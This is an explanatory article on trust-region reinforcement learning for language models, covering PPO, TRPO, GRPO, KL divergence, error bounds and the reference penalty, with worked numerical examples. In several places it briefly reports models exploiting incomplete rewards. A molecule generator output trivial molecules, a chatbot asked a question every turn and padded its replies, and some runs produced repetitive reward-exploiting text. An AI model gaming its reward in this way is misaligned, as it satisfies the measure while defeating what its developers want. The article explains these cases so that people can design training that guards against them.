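# Trust-region reinforcement learning for language models after a supervised start

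## The supervised start, the reference model and the two limits

Trust-region reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a model by reward while keeping each change to the model small. Developers usually train a language model to imitate example responses before the reward stage. In the reward stage, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The name comes from numerical optimisation, where an algorithm often optimises a simpler approximation of the target function. The trust region is the area around the current point where the approximation is accurate enough to use.

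The reward stage often includes two limits on how much the model changes. A step limit keeps each update close to the version of the model that generated the current batch of responses. A reference penalty discourages drift from a stored copy of the model, normally the supervised start, which is the model at the end of the imitation stage. Writers call both limits trust regions, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other.

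### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

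The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the response can also count as a single action. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the usual setup when the reward comes from human preferences. The model takes a prompt from a dataset and writes one response, which receives one score, and the episode ends.

This policy has already learned a great deal, unlike the agents of classic reinforcement learning, which begin by acting at random. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. It may well follow a quiz question with another one because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, quiz questions in its training text usually come in lists.

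Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to respond to prompts. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to raise the probability of each response token, given everything before it. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss excludes the prompt tokens. How much the model has to learn at this stage varies between recipes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a short supervised phase taught the model the response and tool-call formats and some reasoning behaviour, and it learned the rest through large-scale reinforcement learning.

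Imitation needs someone to supply a good response, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score, or reward, which can be learned or verifiable. A learned reward is the output of a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A verifiable reward comes from a checker such as an answer key or a test suite. In one of Lambert's examples, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and earns 1 if the checker extracts 77 from its response and 0 otherwise. No such checker exists for judging whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, so a reward model scores it instead.

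### The policy gradient and the advantage

The aim of the reward stage is to raise the average reward of the policy's own responses. Ordinary calculus does not get there directly, since nobody can differentiate a test suite or the random draw of a token. The policy gradient gets round this with an identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Write R(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives that response. Then

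gradient of the average reward = average of R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where the average on the right runs over responses that the policy itself has sampled. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so every token in the response gets a push in proportion to the reward. The reward function can stay a black box.

This raw estimate is very noisy. If all rewards are positive, the update raises the probability of every sampled response, good or bad, and only the differences in the size of the increase carry information. Subtracting a baseline can reduce this noise considerably, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response itself. The result is the advantage, which is how much better a response, or a token, did than the policy's average for that prompt.

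Suppose the model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and gets one right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong attempt an advantage of −0.25, so the update makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt don't contribute to the update.

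The identity holds for responses drawn from the current policy, and training only on such responses is called on-policy. Most training is slightly off-policy, because developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the batch belongs to an earlier version of the model, called the behaviour policy. To correct for this, the software multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The step limit concerns how far the two policies can differ before this correction becomes unreliable.

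### The three stages of InstructGPT

The recipe that became standard around the launch of ChatGPT dates from earlier in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

In the first stage, labellers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them for 16 passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass, which is usually a sign of too much training. But the team kept the longer training because it improved both the reward-model score and human ratings.

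The second stage produced the reward. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to score responses so that the difference between two scores equals the log odds that a labeller prefers the first response to the second. A difference of 1 therefore means that a labeller prefers the first response about 73% of the time. The team also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters and found that its training could be unstable.

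The third stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts using PPO, which has a built-in step limit. Training began from the supervised model, π₀, which also served as the fixed reference model.

 The quantity to maximise was the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes a response twice as likely as the supervised model did, the response loses 0.69β from its score. If it makes the response half as likely, the response gains the same amount. Ouyang and colleagues added the term to curb over-optimisation, in which the measured reward goes on rising while the quality it stands for falls. In their main models they also mixed in some continued pretraining, to repair losses on older benchmarks.

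They had reason to be wary of the reward that PPO was training the policy to maximise. Their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth in 69.6% of cases.

The pipeline still worked. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt in 71%. They also preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Supervised fine-tuning alone beat careful prompting, and PPO beat supervised fine-tuning. But these figures compare whole training stages, so they don't isolate the penalty's contribution.

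Training for leading open models now repeats the same sequence several times in parallel. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It merged more than ten of them by training one final model to match their token probabilities on text that the final model had generated.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

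Both limits require a measure of distance between policies, which compares the model's output probabilities rather than its weights. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, an update might change their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here that is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2, which means the update moved a fifth of the total probability from some tokens to others. TV ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that give probability to entirely different tokens.

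KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two sets of probabilities, with the average taken under the first of them. For the new distribution measured from the old,

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. In the opposite direction, old from new, the KL is about 0.092. Because its value depends on the direction, KL is not a distance in the everyday sense. It also has no upper bound.

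The direction of the KL matters more when a token is rare. If a token rises from a probability of 0.001 to 0.1 and the other probabilities shrink to make room, the KL of new from old is about 0.37 nats. If the token falls from 0.1 to 0.001 instead, the KL is about 0.10 nats, although TV is 0.099 in both cases. The InstructGPT penalty uses this direction, new from reference, so it penalizes a policy more for taking up responses the supervised model would hardly ever have given than for dropping responses the supervised model used to give.

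Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of TV by half the KL. In the three-token example, the squared TV is 0.04 and half the KL is 0.043, so the bound is nearly tight. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the inequality to justify replacing a limit on TV with a limit on KL. The replacement works only in that direction, because a small TV does not guarantee a small KL.

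The KL between two policies over a whole response is the sum of the expected KL at each token, so a 500-token response with an expected KL of 0.001 nats at each token has a total KL of 0.5 nats. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

### Two limits with different centres

The step limit centres on the behaviour policy because an objective that reweights old samples by the importance ratio matches the true objective, in value and in slope, only where the current policy and the behaviour policy coincide. Further out, it can improve when the true objective does not. The textbook method maximises this objective while keeping TV from the behaviour policy below a threshold δ for every possible preceding text. *TROLL* (2025) offers a particularly clean version using KL. At each token, it replaces the distribution that the update proposes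 with the nearest one within a set KL of the previous policy. When the next batch of samples arrives, the centre moves to the model that produced them.

The reference penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed model. The argument for it is that the reward model was trained on responses resembling those of the supervised model, and that the supervised model is known to write decent prose. Both reasons apply whether the samples are fresh or stale. The penalty is usually not a hard limit, so a large enough reward can outweigh it for any amount of drift.

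At the first update, the policy, the behaviour policy and the reference are the same model, which may be one source of confusion between the two limits. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the KL term that ties a policy to its supervised model as "a trust-region penalty". *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region around "a fixed reference policy", but says the reference is typically the old policy, which changes during training. Lambert separates the two limits under the heading "Double Regularization" and warns readers of his PPO code that the probabilities stored at sampling time do not necessarily come from the reference model.

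The two limits need to be separate because small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a policy always begins its response with "Yes", and each update moves 0.01 of the probability from "Yes" to "No". Each update satisfies a step limit of 0.01 in TV, but after 100 updates the policy always begins with "No".

An engineer who tracked only the KL of each update would see even less sign of how far the policy had moved. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 99% to 1% in 98 updates of one percentage point each, no single update has a KL above 0.004 nats, and all 98 add up to about 0.05. The KL between the starting and final policies, however, is 4.5 nats.

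The reference penalty also cannot replace a step limit. If the reference gives "Yes" and "No" equal chances, and one update takes the policy from 70% "Yes" to 30%, the KL from the reference is 0.082 nats both before and after the update, so the penalty stays the same. But the update has moved 40% of the probability, far too much for the old samples to be a dependable guide.

Neither limit implies the other, so a training run can use both, as InstructGPT did, or either one, or neither. There are three positions on which to use. The first is to limit every update, because an update is only as reliable as the samples it is based on. The second is to penalise distance from the supervised start, because a series of small steps, each sound on its own, can still lead to a bad policy. The third is to use fewer constraints and rely more on the reward. Practice has moved some way towards the third.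 Lambert reports that many teams training models to reason with verifiable rewards have switched off the KL penalty, and that PPO-style methods often take only one gradient step per batch, so their built-in step limit never takes effect.

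## The case for limiting every update

The argument for limiting each update starts from an exact formula for how much better one policy is than another. To apply the formula, a developer would need responses from the updated policy before making the update. Practical methods use responses from the old policy instead, which are a good substitute only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

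### The performance difference identity

Sham Kakade and John Langford published the formula in 2002. Write μ for the behaviour policy, π for the updated policy and J for a policy's average reward. When the model writes tokens y₁, y₂ and so on and receives one reward at the end, the identity is

J(π) − J(μ) = average of [ A(s₁, y₁) + A(s₂, y₂) + … ] over responses from π.

Here sₜ is the text before token t, and A(sₜ, yₜ) is the token's advantage under the behaviour policy μ. It measures how much the expected final reward changes when yₜ comes next and μ generates the rest.

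Suppose μ solves a problem 40% of the time, and the updated policy writes a three-token answer to it. After the first token, μ would succeed 50% of the time. After the second it would succeed 30% of the time, and the third token completes a correct answer. The three advantages are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.7. They add up to 0.6, which is the reward of 1 minus μ's average reward of 0.4. The intermediate success rates cancel in this way for any response, so the identity holds however different the two policies are.

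An update therefore cannot lower the average reward if, after every possible text, the new policy's choices have an average advantage of zero or more. But *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that a policy that learns from estimated advantages will typically get some situations wrong. Whether the update helps then depends on how often the new policy reaches the texts it handles well and the texts it handles badly, and the old samples don't contain that information.

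The surrogate objective uses the importance ratio to reweight each next token in the texts that μ generated. This accounts for how π would continue a given text, but it does not account for how π would often have arrived at a different text.

A small example shows how much this can matter. A prompt asks for two binary digits that add up to 1. The behaviour policy writes each digit as a 1 with probability 0.1, so its average reward is 0.18. The updated policy uses probability q instead.

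| q | TV from the behaviour policy, per digit | Average reward forecast by the surrogate | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0 |

Most of the old samples are 00, and changing either digit alone would earn the reward. The surrogate adds the gains from the two changes, but making both changes gives 11, which earns nothing. This causes little error for a small step. For the largest step, the surrogate predicts a reward of 1.62, which is above the maximum, while the true reward is zero.

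### A lower bound on the true reward

In this example, the forecast is too high by exactly twice the squared TV. Schulman and colleagues proved that the error always has a limit of this kind. In their proof, the two policies act side by side and choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first step at which they differ, but not for later ones. An error therefore requires at least two differences, so it is of order α².

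The full result is

J(π) ≥ L(π) − 4γA_max / (1 − γ)² × α²,

where L(π) is the surrogate's forecast, α is the largest TV between the two policies in any situation, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a TV of 0.01 allows for an error of about four times the largest advantage.

The right-hand side equals J(μ) when the policy has not moved, and it never exceeds the true J(π). Any update that raises it from there therefore raises the true reward too. Repeating such updates gives a series of policies that never get worse, provided the advantages are exact.

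The main argument for limiting each step is that, for small steps, the predicted gain is proportional to the step size, while the possible error is proportional to the square of the step size. Halving the step halves the gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter. So if the surrogate has any slope, a small enough uphill step is certain to improve the policy. A large step could make the policy worse, even if it looks good on the old samples.

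### How TRPO takes a step

By Pinsker's inequality, the same theorem holds with a penalty on KL. Schulman and colleagues found that a penalty as large as the theorem requires would make the steps very small. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), therefore maximises the surrogate under a fixed limit δ on the KL of the old policy from the new one.

TRPO's second compromise is to limit the average KL over the sampled situations. The theorem concerns the largest KL in any situation, but limiting that would require a separate constraint for every situation. The researchers could compare the two versions only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the policy learned somewhat more slowly under the stricter limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave the average version its own guarantee by using δ to bound how much worse one update can make the policy.

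To compute an update, TRPO simplifies both parts of the problem near the current parameters. It replaces the surrogate with a straight line whose slope is the policy gradient, g. A straight line won't do for the KL, which is zero at the current policy and has no slope there, so TRPO uses a quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd.

Here d is the change in the parameters, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the KL rises as the parameters change. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the solution as d = √(2δ / vᵀFv) v, where v = F⁻¹g is the direction of the step.

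Suppose a model has two parameters with equal gradients of 1, but the first affects the output probabilities much more, so that F has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With δ = 0.01, TRPO changes the first parameter by 0.0014 and the second by 0.14. An ordinary gradient step would change both by the same amount, and the change to the first would use up nearly all of the permitted KL.

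Inverting F directly is practical only for tiny networks, so TRPO finds v with the conjugate gradient method, which solves Fv = g using only products of F with vectors. Because the linear objective and the quadratic KL are approximations, TRPO then uses a line search to shorten the step until the actual KL is within the limit.

Schulman and colleagues used a KL limit of δ = 0.01 to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. They compared TRPO with the natural gradient, which moves in the same direction but fixes the step's multiplier instead of its KL divergence. Even with a tuned multiplier, the natural gradient never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. TRPO learned all three gaits. This is good evidence for choosing the step size by how much it changes the policy, at least for small networks.

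Their network for playing Atari games had 33,500 parameters. F would have about 1.1 billion entries for that network and 49 billion billion for a language model with 7 billion parameters. TRPO never has to store F, but for every update it must differentiate the KL twice for each product, and the conjugate gradient method keeps several working vectors as long as the full list of parameters. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, still say that TRPO scales poorly to language models because second-order optimisation is computationally demanding.

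### PPO's two substitutes

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to try to keep TRPO's reliability while using only ordinary gradients. They also wanted a method that worked with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and with networks that share parameters between tasks, because TRPO was compatible with neither. Both of the objectives they proposed allow several passes over the same batch.

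The first subtracts a KL penalty from the surrogate:

average of [ r × A − β × KL(μ, π) ],

where r is the importance ratio and A the advantage. The KL here is from the behaviour policy, so this is a step limit and not a reference penalty, although both use the letter β. Since no single β suits every problem, the algorithm adjusts it after each update. If the target KL is 0.01, it doubles β when the measured KL exceeds 0.015 and halves β when the KL is below about 0.0067.

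The second objective has no KL term. It is the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. A common value of ε is 0.2. When the clipped term is the smaller one, a further change in the ratio has no effect on the objective, so the token contributes no gradient.

| | Ratio below 1 − ε | Ratio within the interval | Ratio above 1 + ε |
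|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

If a token has an old probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, its gradient vanishes once its probability passes 0.6. If updates for other tokens have instead lowered its probability to 0.3, the gradient remains and pushes it back up. The minimum in the formula causes this asymmetry. Without it, a token that had moved far in the wrong direction would get no correction.

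Clipping is loosely connected to the theory. TV equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the behaviour policy. In the earlier three-token example, the ratios are 1.4, 0.67 and 0.5, which gives a TV of 0.2. PPO uses only the sampled token's ratio. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* therefore criticises PPO's clipping as a limit on a noisy, single-sample estimate of TV.

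In the 2017 experiments, having some limit on each update mattered much more than which limit was used. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks, three times each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74, and the best fixed penalty 0.72.

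### What GRPO changes

PPO needs an advantage for each action. This usually means training a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the reward from each point onwards. For a language model, this takes a lot of compute, and the predictions are often noisy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, as in the earlier example of four attempts at a mathematics problem. Every token in the correct attempt there gets the same advantage of 0.75, including any that did not help.

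GRPO changes how PPO estimates which responses were good, but it keeps PPO's importance ratios and uses the same clipping to limit each step. The arguments for and against clipping therefore apply to both methods.

### The bound for a long response

TRPO's theorem does not carry over directly to language models. Their training normally has no discounting, so γ is 1 and the penalty in the bound becomes infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives a version for responses of at most T tokens:

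J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1) × (largest TV)²,

where L′ is the gain that the surrogate forecasts and ξ is the largest absolute reward. The derivation starts from an exact expression for the surrogate's error. Each term in it multiplies the change at one token by the combined change at all later tokens, so a response contributes an error only if the policy has changed in at least two places. About T²/2 pairs of places exist, which is why the penalty grows with the square of the length.

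For the two binary digits, the bound allows an error of four times the squared TV, and the actual error was half that, so the bound is reasonably tight. But if T is 1,000, ξ is 1 and the largest TV is 0.01, the penalty is about 200, while no update can gain more than 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require a largest TV of about 0.0002.

A second bound in the same work replaces the penalty with 4ξ times the expected sum of the TVs at all tokens. If every token has a TV of 0.01, the penalty is 40 instead of 200, so the bound is still useless. The second bound helps most when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. If five tokens each have a TV of 0.005 and the rest don't change, the penalty is 0.1, compared with about 50 under the first bound.

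The theory therefore gives a good reason to limit updates, but it doesn't guarantee that the updates developers make are safe. The bound allows for errors at every position adding up in the worst possible way, so an update can be harmless even when the bound is too loose to be useful. The relationships between the quantities still carry over to practice. The possible error grows with the square of the step size, and a response twice as long needs steps about half as large for the same assurance.

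Several teams have tried to close the gap. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers responses of 4,096 tokens with a KL of at most 0.0001 at any token. Under the older bound, the error could be as large as 1,677, because that bound assumes that the difference between the texts the two policies reach grows in proportion to the number of tokens written. Li and colleagues used KL to show that this difference grows at most with the square root of that number, which reduces the largest possible error to 35.

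Li and colleagues reduced the bound further by using the divergence between whole responses. If that divergence is small, the texts cannot differ much at any position, and the bound grows only in proportion to T. With a total KL of 0.01, the possible error is 8.2, or 4.1 if TV is also measured directly. They describe this as a 409-fold improvement, but only the new bound in that comparison uses the TV measurements. On equal terms the improvement is about 200-fold, and 4.1 is still more than the maximum reward. In the conference abstract, they claim more modestly that their method "reduces the vacuity" of the traditional bounds.

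All of these tighter bounds depend on the token with the largest divergence, and a low average doesn't rule out a very large divergence at one token. If one text has a KL of 1 and every other text has a KL of zero, the average can be arbitrarily close to zero when that text is rare enough. Clipping can also fail when the sampling and training software assign different probabilities to the same token. If the sampling software gives it 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. When the advantage is negative, PPO doesn't clip this ratio, so the gradient is multiplied by 900.

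Trust Region Masking excludes a whole response from the update if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. This removes the most destructive gradients, but Li and colleagues' bound applies only if every text the model could produce meets the threshold, in which case the mask removes nothing. Otherwise the bound does not apply, even when the mask rejects very few responses. The rejection rate is thus mainly a test of whether the theory's assumptions hold. Li and colleagues trained with a threshold of 0.05 on the largest KL, which is 500 times the value they used to illustrate the bound.

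Masking also removes long responses more often, since they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, about 90% of 1,000-token responses remain but only 37% of 10,000-token responses do. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a limit that varies within the response. A change to an early token affects everything after it, so the limit is strictest at the start and loosens towards the end. The method also limits the total drift up to each token.

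### Whether clipping keeps the policy close

An older objection accepts the theory but denies that PPO puts it into practice. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) noted that every ratio equals 1 when training on a new batch begins. Clipping therefore does not affect the first gradient step, and nothing else in the objective stops that step from going too far. Its size depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. When the team trained a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit, although the average KL stayed low.

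Later steps can break the limit too. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) explained in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that clipping removes only the gradient from the clipped action (in a language model, a token). Updates for other actions can still push its ratio further out because all the actions share one network. The conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clipping interval by the end. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, although the upper limit was 1.2.

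A ratio within the interval doesn't guarantee a small KL. Suppose an update changes three tokens' probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the sampled token is the first. Its ratio is 1, but the KL of the old policy from the new one is infinite because the third token, which the old policy could produce, now has probability 0.

These results show that clipping discourages large changes but does not prevent them. It is less clear how much clipping contributes to PPO's success. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard PPO software included several additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each of the following average rewards.

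| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO without the additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that the additions often mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and that PPO without clipping came close to the standard version on two of the three tasks. However, they tuned the unclipped version separately, and its learning rates ended up four to eight times lower than those for standard PPO. A low learning rate also keeps updates small, so their results are evidence that clipping can be replaced, but much weaker evidence that a policy can safely take large steps.

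Wang and colleagues got a different result when they loosened the limit. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.6, or removing clipping, led to failure on all their robot tasks. The other study's separate tuning may explain the disagreement.

Truly PPO adds a KL penalty once the policy leaves the trust region. The penalty pulls the policy back, whereas PPO's clipping only removes the incentive to move further away. Truly PPO earned a higher average reward than PPO on five of six robot tasks, including 4,085 against 3,276 on the walker task. The objection to clipping is therefore an argument for a more effective step limit.

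A final criticism of clipping is that it restricts unlikely actions far more than likely ones. With ε = 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.6 can gain 0.12 in one update, but an action with a probability of 0.2 can gain only 0.04. In *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) analysed a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, in which the policy initially preferred the second. Because the second action came up more often and could gain more each time, the expected probability of the best action fell from 0.2 to 0.176 after one update and to about 0.001 after six. In trials on this problem and a continuous version of it, about 30% of runs got stuck on an inferior choice. To address this, they widened the clipping interval for unlikely actions as far as a fixed KL limit allowed.

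Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are unlikely at any given point. If clipping held exactly, a useful token with a probability of 0.001 could rise only to 0.0012 in one update and would need 35 updates to reach 0.5. This is one reason several newer methods limit an estimate of the divergence instead of the ratio.

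## The case for penalising distance from the supervised model

A step limit cannot make up for a reward that leaves out part of what people want. Researchers introduced the reference penalty because they expected their rewards to be incomplete and wanted to keep what the model had learned by imitation, much of which no reward described.

### Rewards that leave things out

The penalty's first use on a pretrained sequence model was in music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 melodies. They then improved it by reinforcement learning with rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They knew the rules were incomplete, so they kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised the new policy for diverging from it.

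A version trained on the rules alone soon drifted away from the melodies. The frozen copy gave its choices a typical probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38, which is what each of the network's 38 possible actions would have if all were equally likely. The versions that used the frozen copy stayed closer to it and still corrected most of the faults, such as overlong repeats, whose share of notes fell from 63% to almost zero. Listeners preferred these versions to the pretrained network. The team did not ask them about the rules-only version, so the study shows that it drifted but not that people disliked the result.

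A reference penalty gives little protection against an exploit that the reference model would often produce anyway. When the same team generated drug-like molecules, the model could exploit the reward by writing only a nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbons, and the team had to add rules against both. Even then, the model favoured simple molecules rich in carbon, partly because carbon was already very likely under the pretrained network.

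Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) made the case for the penalty in language models. It rewarded a chatbot for asking questions and for signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as cheerful replies, longer conversations and laughter. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it became polite and cheerful in mostly realistic English. Users rated each chatbot on five seven-point scales. The penalised versions averaged totals of 14.0 to 14.7, against 11.9 for the best version without the penalty.

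Part of that gap arises because the penalty also corrects an error that comes from learning on fixed data. The chatbots learned from a set of 14,232 exchanges and could not try out new responses, and the learning method tends to overestimate the value of responses that are rare in such data. The penalty preserved the quality of the language, but the reward did not improve it. The penalised chatbots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model they started from, without getting better quality ratings.

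### The objective for a learned reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined the penalty with a reward model. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Labellers picked the best of four texts, and the reward model learned from their choices. When those texts all come from the original model, the reward model's training data doesn't cover the very different texts that a changed policy might produce.

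One remedy is to keep collecting judgements on the current policy's texts. This helped with summaries, where labellers preferred the resulting model on about 65% of articles, but it made the software complicated and the labels hard to check. The other remedy is to keep the policy near the texts that labellers have already judged. The objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where r is the reward, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. InstructGPT later used the same penalty, written as a log ratio for each response.

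Ziegler and colleagues gave two more reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the policy's output, and it was part of the definition of the story tasks. They asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

But the penalty could not correct flaws in the labellers' judgements. The summarising models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other, and labellers still preferred their summaries to human-written ones.

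In practice the penalty applies token by token, because the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and the reference gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The log ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.41. With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.069 from the first token's reward, leaves the second's unchanged and adds 0.041 to the third's. An early token can lead to text where the two models disagree more, so its advantage has to include the penalties on later tokens as well as its own.

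### Ziegler's controller

A fixed β does not fix how far the policy drifts. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target KL and let the software adjust β:

e = clip( (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

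If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 6.6, the error is 10% and β rises by 1%. If the measured KL is 9, the error is 50%, but the clip reduces it to 20% and β rises by 2%. That is the largest possible increase, so doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments. PPO's adaptive step limit can double its own β in a single adjustment.

The team set the target at 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. These figures cover a whole continuation of 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token. Setting a target does not guarantee that the KL stays low, however. A later paper that used adaptive control, *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), reports discarding any run that ended with a KL above 20, because such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

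### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z.

Substituting this for the reward makes the reference probabilities cancel, and the objective becomes

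β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference, a method for approximating probability distributions.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the exponentials of reward divided by β are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its exponential and rescaling so that they sum to 1 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A smaller β moves the policy further from the reference.

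| β | Optimal probabilities | Average reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.002, 0.05, 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Close to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 55 when β = 0.25. Doubling both β and the reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's texts. Two responses with the same reward keep their original proportions at the optimum, so a good but unusual response stays rarer than an equally good common one.

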